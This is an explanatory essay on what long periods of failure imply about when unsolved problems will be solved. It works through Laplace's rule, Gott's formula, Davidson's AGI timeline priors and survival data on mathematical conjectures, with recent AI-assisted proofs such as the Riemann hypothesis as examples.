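# What a long history of failure says about when an unsolved technical problem will be solved

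## Stalls, breakthroughs and what it means to be near a solution

Some scientific and engineering problems stay open for decades while able people work on them, and then somebody solves them within months. A recent and rather extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers spread along the number line, which mathematicians tried and failed to prove for 167 years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had produced in about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. Two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

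At the start of 2026 the hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and it is not obvious what that implied about how much longer it would stay open. The long history may have meant that the problem was extremely hard and would outlast everyone then alive. Or it may have been fairly weak evidence, since every problem that people solve late has a history like that until they solve it. The same question arises for technologies that nobody has yet managed to build. The most relevant here is artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, which researchers have been trying to create since the 1950s.

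### What counts as a stall

A stall is a period in which people try to solve a problem and none succeeds, even if they make partial progress. Establishing that people were trying is harder than it sounds.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, scattered thousands of questions through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023 and marks each one as open or solved. By August 2026 the site had 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Many of the open problems are not stalls. The "open" label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one, as Sawhney and Sellke explained in *Early science acceleration experiments with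 GPT-5* (2025), so it does not show that anyone tried to solve the problem and failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that many of the Erdős problems AI systems solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and that the solutions were small changes to well-known techniques.

On Christmas morning 2025, a student named Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated solution to Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. A forecaster who assumed the problem was still unsolved would have counted 48 years of failure after the answer was already in print.

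A period when nobody attempts a problem tells us almost nothing about how hard the problem is. It is not a stall, though it looks like one on a calendar.

In other cases people do try but make no progress. Since the early 1970s, computer scientists have wanted to prove that certain simple tasks need a circuit (a network of elementary logic gates) whose size grows faster than the size of the input. For general circuits, they could prove only that the size grows in proportion to the input. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* quotes Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calling the problem "almost a black hole for research". In November 2026 an AI model at OpenAI produced an argument that, according to an analysis by Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, proves faster growth for the task of checking whether a list contains a repeated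 element. The argument is an intermediate step in a long proof about something else. OpenAI did not announce it, and Williams and Zamir found it while reading the paper. Other specialists have yet to confirm it.

A stall like this is hard to interpret from outside, because one year looks the same as the next and a lack of visible progress drives people away. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that generations of leading mathematicians attempted the problem, but that many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear path. The 167 years therefore overstate the effort spent on it, and nobody recorded by how much.

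A problem can also stall while researchers keep publishing results. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the schoolbook way of multiplying two square ones with n rows takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n to the power 2.807. For tables with 1,024 rows, it takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. Over the following half-century researchers brought the exponent down to 2.371, as Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* recounts. They knew it could not go below 2, since the answer has n² entries and a computer must at least write them down. They wanted the lowest possible exponent, but for 57 years nobody found it. In October 2026 OpenAI reached 2.25, and in November it published a proof that no method can do better. A computer has so far checked that proof only for methods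 that don't use division.

### Near in work and near in time

When people say that a problem is "close to being solved", they may mean that little work seems to remain or that the solution will come soon, and they switch between the two meanings without noticing. Here, a problem is near solution only if somebody is likely to solve it within a stated number of years, however much work seems to be left.

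A project can have most of its steps done and still be years from completion. Suppose a company wants to make a drug in ten chemical steps. Its chemists have nine steps working and need a catalyst for the tenth. They have 6,000 candidate compounds, know that exactly one will work, and can test 200 a year. The job is 90% complete by number of steps, but finding the catalyst will take 15 years on average and could take 30. Then the company buys a machine that tests 200 compounds a day. The chemists still have nine steps working and the same 6,000 candidates, but they will now find the catalyst within a month.

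Real problems are worse than this because researchers aren't given a list. In matrix multiplication, the exponent measured past progress exactly, but it was a poor guide to how much remained because nobody knew the lowest possible exponent. Someone who expected it to reach 2, as many had hoped, would have thought in September 2026 that there was 0.371 still to go. At the average pace since Strassen, that would take nearly fifty more years, though the actual pace was uneven. According to OpenAI's November proof, only 0.121 remained, and a single improvement closed that gap the next month.

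Even a correct judgement of the remaining work may be of little help in predicting when a problem will be solved, though people tend to hear "it needs a new idea" as meaning that a solution is decades away. In March 2026 Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would require either "a new type of mathematics" or a new connection between unrelated areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He may well have been right. In the Hindustan Times's *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that at first glance the proof seemed to use "completely different ingredients" from an important partial result of the month before, while his colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much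 of the proof was new theory. But if the proof did need new mathematics, that mathematics took weeks to develop.

### The forecaster's vocabulary

The hazard rate is the chance that a problem still open now is solved in the next year. The term comes from the study of how long machines last, where it refers to breakdowns. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, says that "only the survivors count", so one divides this year's breakdowns by the number of units still running. For the chemists without their machine, the hazard rate in the first year is 200 out of 6,000, or 1 in 30. After twenty years of failure only 2,000 compounds are left, and the rate is 1 in 10. Had they kept no records and drawn compounds at random each time, the rate would have stayed at about 1 in 30. Such a waiting time is memoryless, meaning that its remaining length does not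 depend on how long one has already waited.

The other terms concern where a forecast comes from. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on decision making. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and everyone felt the work was going well. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he asked each member to write down privately how long the rest would take. The answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. After some thought, the expert said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

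Their two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast based on the steps this particular problem seems to require. The expert's answer was an outside view, a forecast based only on how similar cases went. The similar teams were the reference class, a set of past cases judged similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. The expert had known these figures all along but had still written down roughly the same number as everybody else. This fits Kahneman and Lovallo's observation in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen class will show roughly where the answer lies.

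Most of the difficulty is in choosing the class properly. In October 2026 the Riemann hypothesis belonged to the class of conjectures open for more than a century, which are rarely solved in any given year. It also belonged to the class of famous problems that AI companies were trying to solve, and AI had solved hundreds of long-open problems since September. The two classes led to very different forecasts.

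Outsiders also did not know how many attempts had failed in that more hopeful class, so the cases they heard of were not a fair sample, a problem known as a selection effect. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which Tao said that "Successes are announced and failures are not", and they add that announcements give the number of solutions without the number of attempts. To get both numbers, they fixed the set of problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 open Erdős problems, and the pair gave five AI models $300 per problem to solve them. The best model solved 3% and the other four solved none. That same August, OpenAI had announced new results on ten problems, and someone who followed only such announcements would not have heard of any failures. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, though, since Bloom chose hard problems and OpenAI's budget may have been far larger.

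### Two popular inferences

People draw two opposite conclusions from a long stall, and both sound like common sense.

The argument from failure is that decades of failure mean the solution is far off. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a study of AGI forecasting for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists it among the reasons for doubting that AGI will come soon. But the chemists know that one compound on their list works, so twenty years of ruling out compounds have tripled their hazard rate and brought the solution nearer. If they had kept no records, the failures would have left the rate unchanged. Each failed year would be a reason for pessimism only if they had been unsure from the outset how hard the search was, for example because the list might contain no working compound. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that the problem could have been easy or hard,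 and that failure helps to show which. Davidson makes this assumption openly by supposing an unknown but constant chance of success each year. The assumption is often reasonable, but it establishes only the direction of the change in the odds, and a probability model is needed to estimate the size. The argument also depends on the coming years resembling the past ones, which stopped being true for the chemists when the machine arrived.

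The other is the argument from precedent, which holds that past breakthroughs also followed decades of failure, so this one may be close. It is usually supported by a list of examples. Davidson also gives a list, but to make the more modest point that research sometimes achieves very ambitious goals within a few decades: physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930 and had built an atomic bomb by 1945, and engineers went from no powered flight in 1900 to a moon landing in 1969. He acknowledges that there is "clearly a selection bias in this list".

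To see how much the bias matters, imagine a hundred problems that have each been open for a century, five of which are solved in the next ten years. All five breakthroughs followed a hundred years of failure, but the other ninety-five problems had the same history. A forecaster needs the rate of five in a hundred, which a collection of breakthroughs cannot supply because it contains only stalls that ended. Engineers have the same problem when a test stops while some of the machines are still running. They call such data censored, and they have methods for including the machines that have not yet failed. Leaving those machines out makes waiting times look shorter than they are, much as Kahneman's colleague would have misled the team if he had mentioned only the textbooks that were finished.

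The argument from precedent refutes the view that a long stall rules out an early solution. Beyond that, it shows only that a solution may be close, which is true of nearly any open problem. Its more careful defenders add that the date of a solution depends on peak knowledge, meaning what the best-informed people working on a problem know, so an average expert who sees no way forward has learned little about the date. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not settle the matter in their favour. It is one more stall that ended, and every newspaper is reporting it because it ended.

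Preparing for a technology takes years, so people who assume a long stall will continue may start too late. Those who expect every stall to end soon may spend heavily on preparations that do not fit the technology that eventually arrives. Safety researchers, who work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended and on preventing severe harm from them, have to decide how early to prepare before anyone knows when a breakthrough will come.

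## How years of failure should change a probability

Decades of failure can leave the chance of success next year unchanged, cut it to a quarter, or raise it from zero, depending on the assumptions made about the problem. All three results follow from ordinary probability theory. People who argue about what a long stall means tend to leave their assumptions unstated.

### When the chance is known

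Suppose somebody rolls a die until a 1 comes up. The chance is 1/6 on every roll, and the average wait is six rolls. About 16% of the time, the first ten rolls produce no 1. Even then, the chance on the eleventh roll is still 1/6 and the average wait is another six rolls, so the waiting time is called memoryless. The player learns nothing from the ten failures, having already known the chance of rolling a 1.

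*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) gives the example of a type of atom that stays excited for 20 minutes on average. One that has already been excited for 15 minutes will, on average, stay excited for another 20, as if it had just become excited.

Research problems are hardly ever like this, because nobody knows the hazard rate in advance. To know that mathematicians have a 2% chance each year of proving some conjecture, one would need records of many conjectures almost exactly as hard. The die is still a useful check on what people claim. If sixty years of failure did not change someone's estimate, they must either have been sure from the start how hard the problem was or have expected it to take far longer than sixty years.

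### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Imagine 1,000 open problems that all look alike. For 500 of them, researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding the solution. For the other 500, the chance is 1%. A forecaster who picks one problem at random should put the chance of a solution in the first year at 5.5%.

Thirty years later, about 21 of the easier problems are still open (0.9³⁰ is 4.2%), along with about 370 of the harder ones (0.99³⁰ is 74%). If the forecaster's problem is among these 391, it is very probably one of the harder ones. In the next year, researchers will solve about 2.1 of the easier problems and 3.7 of the harder ones. That is 5.8 out of 391, so the forecaster's estimate has fallen from 5.5% to about 1.5%.

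The forecaster's estimate fell during those thirty years, but no problem became harder. An easy problem that happened to stay open still has its 10% chance. Ord (2023) makes the same point in *The Lindy Effect* about a radioactive substance whose half-life nobody knows: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

The estimated annual chance of a solution falls mostly in the early years. It is 3.5% after ten failed years, 1.5% after thirty and 1.0% after sixty, and then hardly changes because it cannot fall below the 1% for the harder problems. A forecaster who believes in these two groups should therefore be no more pessimistic after 160 years than after 60. Failure also reduces the chance of a solution over a longer period proportionally less than the chance in a single year. Initially, the chance of a solution within thirty years was 61%. After thirty years of failure,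 the chance for the next thirty is 30%, which is much lower but still high enough to justify preparing for a solution.

This floor disappears if some problems have no solution. With 100 impossible problems added to the original 1,000, about 25 hard problems are still open after 300 years alongside the impossible ones, and the chance that a given open problem is solved in the next year is down to 0.2%. A very long stall is informative mainly to people who thought from the beginning that the problem might be impossible, or practically impossible.

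### Laplace's rule

The figures of 10% and 1% were made up. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that someone with no idea of the hazard rate should treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then update on what happens. He used this method to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Laplace's answer doesn't require calculus. Suppose the yearly chance of success, p, is a number picked at random between 0 and 1. Each year another number is picked the same way, and the year is a success if that number is lower than p. After N years of failure, p is the lowest of N + 1 numbers. Next year's number is picked the same way as the others, so it is equally likely to take any of the N + 2 possible places in the order. Only one of those places is below p, so the chance of success next year is 1/(N +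 2).

The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, and the rule gave a chance of 1/66 for 2021. If AGI did not arrive in 2021, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67. The chance of reaching the end of 2036 without AGI was the product of the yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was therefore 16/81, or about 20%. The same cancellation shows that, under this rule, the chance of success within the next N + 1 years is always 50% after N years of failure.

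That figure is very high for an estimate based only on a count of failures, and Davidson traces it to the rule's starting point. With no failures yet, 1/(N + 2) is one half, so somebody who applied the rule at Dartmouth would have put 50% on AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Very ambitious projects rarely succeed that fast, but Laplace's rule doesn't account for this. Sixty-four failures then correct most of this initial optimism, but not all of it.

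### The Berlin Wall and the Lindy effect

Others have reached almost the same rule in different ways. The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. In the usual version, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect another forty. Ord shows that this follows when a hazard rate is constant but unknown, and every value up to some maximum seems equally likely. After t years, the estimated hazard is then roughly 1/t. The chance of lasting to three times the present age is about 1/3, and to four times about 1/4. By this rule, a stalled problem can be expected to stay unsolved for about as long again, though the wait could be much shorter or longer.

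Ord shows that a forecast that keeps falling may well be right, even if the true hazard rises as research accumulates. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to the time elapsed, but nobody knows its initial size. The estimate is then about 2/t, which is 6.7% after thirty years and 3.3% after sixty. The true hazard doubles over that period, but the estimate halves because sixty years without a solution is strong evidence that the hazard was tiny at the start.

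The objection does succeed if the hazard grows exponentially, because the Lindy effect then disappears. Ord suggests this may be why humans do not show the effect, since our risk of dying rises exponentially in later life. In the same set-up, if the hazard grows by 5% a year, the estimated hazard settles at about 5% a year, however long the failure continues. Anyone raising the objection therefore has to argue that the chance of success is compounding, not just that the field is making progress.

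The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the rule by reasoning about when the question is asked. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and reasoned that the timing of his visit was not special. He therefore had a 50% chance of seeing the Wall during the middle half of its life. The Wall's remaining life would be three times its present age at the start of that half and a third of its present age at the end, so it had a 50% chance of lasting between two years and eight months and 24 years more. It came down 20 years later. Gott called this the delta t argument. In its general form, the chance that something lasts at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). A problem that has been open for 64 years has a chance of 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, of staying open for at least 16 more. That leaves a 20% chance of a solution, the same as Laplace's rule gave for AGI.

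Caves objects that Gott knew when the Berlin Wall went up. A traveller who doesn't know a wall's age can reasonably assume that the visit falls at a random point in its life, but can't predict how much longer it will stand, because the prediction needs the age. Someone who knows that the wall is eight years old should start with the probabilities they had given to different lifetimes for a wall of this sort, rule out lifetimes shorter than eight years, and scale up the remaining probabilities. Whether the result resembles Gott's depends entirely on the probabilities they started with.

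Caves shows how badly Gott's formula can do by imagining a guest at a stranger's fiftieth birthday party. The formula gives the stranger a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves also collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and for each of these he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. The formula does not account for the typical lifespan of dogs. Caves concludes that Gott's predictions are reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale, past or future.

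Gott had evidence for his method, though. In 1993 he applied his 95% ranges to the 44 plays then running on and off Broadway. Ord reports that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within the range. Gott also predicted how long 313 world leaders would stay in office, and about 94% left within the range. Caves replies that the ranges are so wide that almost any forecast would have passed. For example, Gott predicted that the musical *Cats* would run for between 100 more days and 415 more years.

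I would trust Ord's explanation of the dispute most if I were a forecaster, because it applies to every set of lifetimes. If we guess, in each year of life of everyone in a population, that the person's remaining years will equal their age, half of the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the lifespans are. The method is right on average over all moments of asking, but it can still give absurd answers in particular cases, such as one more year for a one-year-old and ninety more for a ninety-year-old.

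An open conjecture has no natural maximum age, so the formula doesn't give impossible predictions for it, as it can for a person's lifespan. But people ask about open problems when a partial result appears or a company announces that it's working on one, not at random moments, and these moments may be unusually close to a solution. Caves points out that an established play's balance sheet is far better evidence of how much longer it will run than the number of years it has already run. Similarly, the current state of research on a problem is presumably better evidence than the number of years it has been open.

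### Decades, years and months

Another defect of Laplace's rule is that its answer depends on the unit of time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want to know the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial. The rule then gives a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, so the chance of a quiet one is 67%. The other treats the decade as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. With one-day trials, the answer is very close to 50%.

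The two seismologists disagree because they began with different beliefs. Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever counts as a trial. The seismologist who counts in decades therefore began with a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first decade, while the one who counts in years began with 91%. Similarly, someone who applied the rule to AGI in 1956 would have put the chance of success within ten years at 91% if they counted in years and 99% if they counted in months.

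To fix this, Sevilla and Erdil propose making the unit of time smaller and smaller until the answer settles. If nothing has happened in T years, the chance that nothing happens in the next t years becomes 1/(1 + t/T), which no longer depends on the unit. This is Gott's formula with t/T in place of Y. For AGI at the end of 2020, it implies a 20.0% chance by 2036, compared with 19.8% from counting in years. The correction is negligible after a long stall like this one but large after a short one.

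Sevilla and Erdil first tried a starting belief that is neutral about the scale of the hazard rate. When they combined it with a record of no successes, the chance of ever seeing a success came out as zero. To get a usable answer, they had to take the limit of Laplace's rule or use a second argument that gives the same result, and both amount to adding one imaginary success to the record. Their formula therefore depends on an assumption from outside the record, because a record of only failures cannot by itself yield a chance of success above zero. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is a poor guide when there was good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

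### Davidson's repair

Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the full version of the AGI study, makes this outside information explicit. Instead of Laplace's 50%, the forecaster chooses a first-year chance of success of 1/k, based on how comparable projects have gone. After N failed years, the chance for the next year is 1/(k + N). Laplace's rule is the case where k = 2, so choosing k = 300 is the same as using Laplace's rule and adding 298 imaginary years of failure before the work began.

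To find the chance of success within m years, we again multiply the yearly chances of failure, which are (k + N − 1)/(k + N), then (k + N)/(k + N + 1), and so on for m years. The product simplifies to (k + N − 1)/(k + N + m − 1), the chance of failing every year, so the chance of success is m/(k + N + m − 1). With k = 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. With no failures, it would have been 16/315, or 5.1%, so 64 years of not building AGI lowered the forecast by less than one percentage point. The 4.2% differs from Laplace's 20% only because of the value of k.

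The choice of unit also stops mattering if k changes with it. A first-year chance of 1/300 is roughly a first-month chance of 1/3,600, and with 768 failed months and 192 months to go, the formula again gives 4.2%.

The main task is therefore choosing k, for which Davidson used four reference classes. He put most weight on ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Given how often such fields have succeeded, he thought the chance of AGI within the first fifty years of effort should be between 5% and 50%, which puts the first-year chance between about 1/1,000 and 1/50. He then considered technologies that transformed work and society as a whole, and counted only two in the past ten thousand years, those behind the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. After allowing for the fact that technology now advances much faster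 than it did for most of that period, he arrived at a ceiling of roughly 1/100 on the first-year chance.

He gave his other two classes less weight. One was the other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. If he gave each of them a generous chance, he would predict far more transformations per decade than anybody has ever seen, which was another reason to set a ceiling. The last class was famous mathematical conjectures, for which he had the best data but which he thought were least like AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction.

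One can see what the failures contributed by running the formula with and without them:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | Chance within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/20 | 46% | 16% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Years of failure greatly lower optimists' estimates but barely change pessimists'. Davidson's 2021 conclusion rests on this. He found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tended to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below 15%, but did not justify a figure below 5%. Some people still put the chance at 1%, but sixty-four years of failure alone could not justify that. They had to have believed, before anyone tried, that AGI would probably take many centuries, or to have had some other reason, such as a low opinion of the AI systems of the day.

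Allowing for the possibility that AGI cannot be built lowers the forecast only a little if the assumed first-year chance of success is low. Davidson tried an initial 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-year chance of 1/300 if it is possible, the failures up to 2020 raise the 20% to only 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 3.2%. But with a first-year chance of 1/10, the same failures raise the 20% to 67%. Someone who was sure that AGI would be easy if it were possible therefore has to conclude from its absence that it is probably impossible. Davidson took this as a reason to distrust such high starting values.

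He also had to choose the year from which to count failures. With a first-year chance of 1/300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2% chance of success by 2036. Counting from 2000 raises this to 4.8%, and counting from 1650, when philosophers began trying to treat reasoning as a system of symbols, lowers it to 2.3%. The starting date matters more when the first-year chance is higher, because each failure then lowers the estimate more. With a first-year chance of 1/100, counting from 2000 gives 12% and counting from 1650 gives 3.3%.

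Davidson's final central estimate, an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, was about twice the calendar-year figure because he also accounted for rapid growth in the number of researchers and the amount of computing power. He calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would lower the 8% to 4.6%. In the calendar-year version, nearly all of the drop comes from having eleven years left instead of sixteen, and little comes from the five extra years of failure. All of these forecasts date from 2021 and deliberately leave out how capable AI systems were. Davidson thought at the time that this omission made his near-term figures too high. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so it probably now makes the forecast too low.

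### Progress that nobody can see

Every rule so far treats all failed years alike, which Davidson acknowledges is unrealistic. Suppose a proof requires three lemmas (intermediate results), and nobody can start on one until the previous one is finished. Researchers have a 10% chance each year of finishing the current lemma, can finish at most one a year, and publish nothing until the whole proof is done.

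Success is impossible in the first two years. After ten failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 2.1%. After thirty it is 5.5%, and after sixty it is 7.4%. The chance rises towards 10% because it becomes more and more likely that only the last lemma is missing. After thirty failed years, there is a 55% chance that two of the three lemmas have already been proved.

Over thirty years of failure, the yearly chance of a solution rose from zero to 5.5% in this case, but fell from 5.5% to 1.5% for the 1,000 problems of two kinds. An outsider who sees only whether a problem has been solved has the same record in both cases, thirty years without a solution, and cannot tell from it which case this is.

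The rise in the yearly chance depends on knowing that each step is only moderately hard. In practice one of the lemmas might be nearly impossible, and after a hundred years of failure we would start to suspect so. Davidson examined a version in which AGI requires ten steps in sequence and nobody knows how hard any of them is. The yearly chance then starts near zero, climbs to a peak and slowly declines. He set the chance of success within the first hundred years to be the same as under his simple rule. After about fifty years the yearly chance overtook the one from the simple rule, and from then on neither was more than about twice the other.

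He got a similar result when the parts of the problem could be finished in any order. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the simple rule gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. If the chance over the first hundred years is again held fixed, this rises to 5.4% for two independent parts and 6.9% for a hundred.

These differences are small because the forecaster in Davidson's calculations doesn't know how many steps remain, and there may be just one. Learning how many remain would change the answer far more than the number of failed years does. If the forecaster learned that the proof with three lemmas still lacked two, the chance for next year would drop to zero, whereas if it lacked only the last, the chance would be 10%.

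### Which facts decide the size of the change

All of these calculations use the method that Caves recommends for the Wall. A forecaster writes down how likely each total waiting time seemed before anybody tried, removes the times that have already passed, and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to one. The length of the stall determines only which times to remove. The result also depends on the original probabilities, so the forecaster has to look for evidence about those.

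How much years of failure should lower the probability of success depends on how sure one could have been about the problem's difficulty at the start. Davidson considers a problem with a 1/100 chance of being solved in the first year, followed by fifty years of failure. If experience with many very similar problems had made the 1/100 nearly as firm as the odds of a die, the annual chance should fall only to about 1/105. Under his standard rule it falls to 1/150. If there was good reason to expect the problem to be either very easy or extremely hard, it falls to 1/600. Davidson found the fall to 1/600 much too steep for AGI and the fall to 1/105 much too slight. That seems right to me for most research problems, though it is a judgement rather than a calculation.

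The stall also has to be long compared with the wait that people had reason to expect. Twenty years is a long stall for a routine engineering task but a short one for a problem that everybody expected to take three centuries. When N is much smaller than k, a forecaster is roughly in the position of the person with the die, and another decade of failure should barely change the estimate. When N is much larger than k, the starting value makes little difference, and Gott's simple formula is about as good as anything more elaborate.

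Some failed years still bring a problem closer to being solved, as they do for the chemists with their list and for mathematicians who finish a lemma that the eventual proof will use. Researchers who try one unrelated idea after another make no such progress unless they learn from the ideas that fail. Partial results are evidence of progress only if they are steps towards the solution. Without such evidence, anyone could claim unseen progress on any problem.

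Finally, N should include only years in which people were trying to solve the problem under conditions roughly like those of future years. Decades in which an Erdős problem was forgotten do not count, and the chemists' yearly rate before they had their machine does not predict their rate afterward.

For AGI, the starting value mattered more than anything else. In 2021, two people could agree about all 64 years of failure and still put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1.5% and 9%, because one started from 1/1,000 and the other from 1/100. Under Davidson's rule, their yearly estimates would come within a factor of two of each other only after 800 years of failure. Finding out how long comparable problems have taken would help them much more than waiting for more failures.

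## How long famous mathematical conjectures stayed open

Mathematical conjectures provide the cleanest data on how long problems stay unsolved. A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody believes but cannot prove. It usually first appears in a dated paper or letter, and it stays open until somebody publishes a proof or a counterexample. Inventions rarely have such clear dates. Historians can disagree, for example, about when people started trying to fly and which machine flew first.

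The dates of conjectures are sometimes doubtful too. P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, asks whether a computer can quickly find a solution whenever it can quickly check one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but no known way of finding one is much faster than trying every group. Stephen Cook stated the problem precisely in 1971, but *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) notes that Kurt Gödel had already raised it in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Lipton and Regan also mention the honeycomb conjecture, which says that hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary. It was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. It was therefore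 open for more than 2,000 years, though it seems unlikely that many people were trying to prove it for most of that time.

Three studies have used such dates to estimate how long a famous conjecture stays open, and two of them ended with a forecast for P versus NP.

### Eighteen solved problems

In December 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland wrote in *New Scientist* that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) describes the method. Arbesman and Courtland based their forecast on the spread of times that 18 solved problems had stayed open, and used no information about the mathematics of P versus NP.

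A reader objected on the magazine's website that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved". The objection is right, and this selection effect can be very large. Suppose mathematicians had posed conjectures at a steady pace over the past hundred years, and each had a 1% chance of being solved in any year, making the average wait 100 years. About 37% of the conjectures would have been solved by now, after an average of only 28 years.

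### Hisano and Sornette's 144 conjectures

Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette, of ETH Zurich, added the open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 that they could not date. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had proved or disproved 60 by January 2012, and 84 were still open. They recorded the age of each open conjecture.

They found that the number of new conjectures on the list had grown by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. They then simulated lists in which conjectures appeared at that growing pace and each had a random waiting time until it was solved. A constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years, produced lists much like the real one, and they could not reject this model.

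That is a weak result, as they acknowledge. They also tried three other families of waiting-time distributions, and none fitted significantly worse. One was the lognormal, in which the yearly chance of a solution eventually falls as a problem ages. Their data therefore cannot show whether a conjecture that has been open for 200 years still has a 1% chance of being solved next year or a much smaller one. They concluded that they could not give a meaningful answer, because mathematics had changed too much over the centuries and they had too few data. The journal version of the paper had a more cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

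A simple calculation roughly reproduces the 0.01. If the whole list grows by 2% a year and the hazard rate is constant, the number of solved conjectures eventually grows by 2% a year too. With 60 solved conjectures, that means 1.2 new solutions a year from the 84 open ones, or a yearly chance of 1.4% for each. Hisano and Sornette's comparison left out conjectures younger than 20 years or solved in under 20, leaving 42 solved and 80 open. The same calculation then gives 0.84 out of 80, or about 1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the ratio of solved to open conjectures, and a list with too many of either will distort it.

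### How a survival curve uses open problems

A survival curve shows what share of conjectures are still open at each age. It is usually drawn with the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open problem for as long as it has been observed. In a hypothetical set of five conjectures, mathematicians solved three after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two are still open at ages 20 and 60.

All five conjectures were still open when they reached age 10, and one was solved at that age, so the curve drops from 100% to 80%. The conjecture that is now 20 years old counts as open at age 10, but we have no data on it past age 20, so it leaves the calculation there. At age 40, three conjectures remain and one is solved, so the curve drops by a third, from 80% to 53%. At age 100, the only conjecture left is solved, and the curve drops to zero. The estimated median time to solution is therefore 100 years.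 Using only the three solved conjectures would give a median of 40.

The method assumes that an open conjecture leaves the calculation only because its later years have not happened yet, and that it was as likely to be solved as other conjectures of the same age. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curve.

In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected dates for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that the survival curve closely followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of the conjectures still open at any age were still open 117 years later. The group left the last point, at 750 years, out of the fit because the survival curve had reached zero there, as it does at age 100 in the example, and the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

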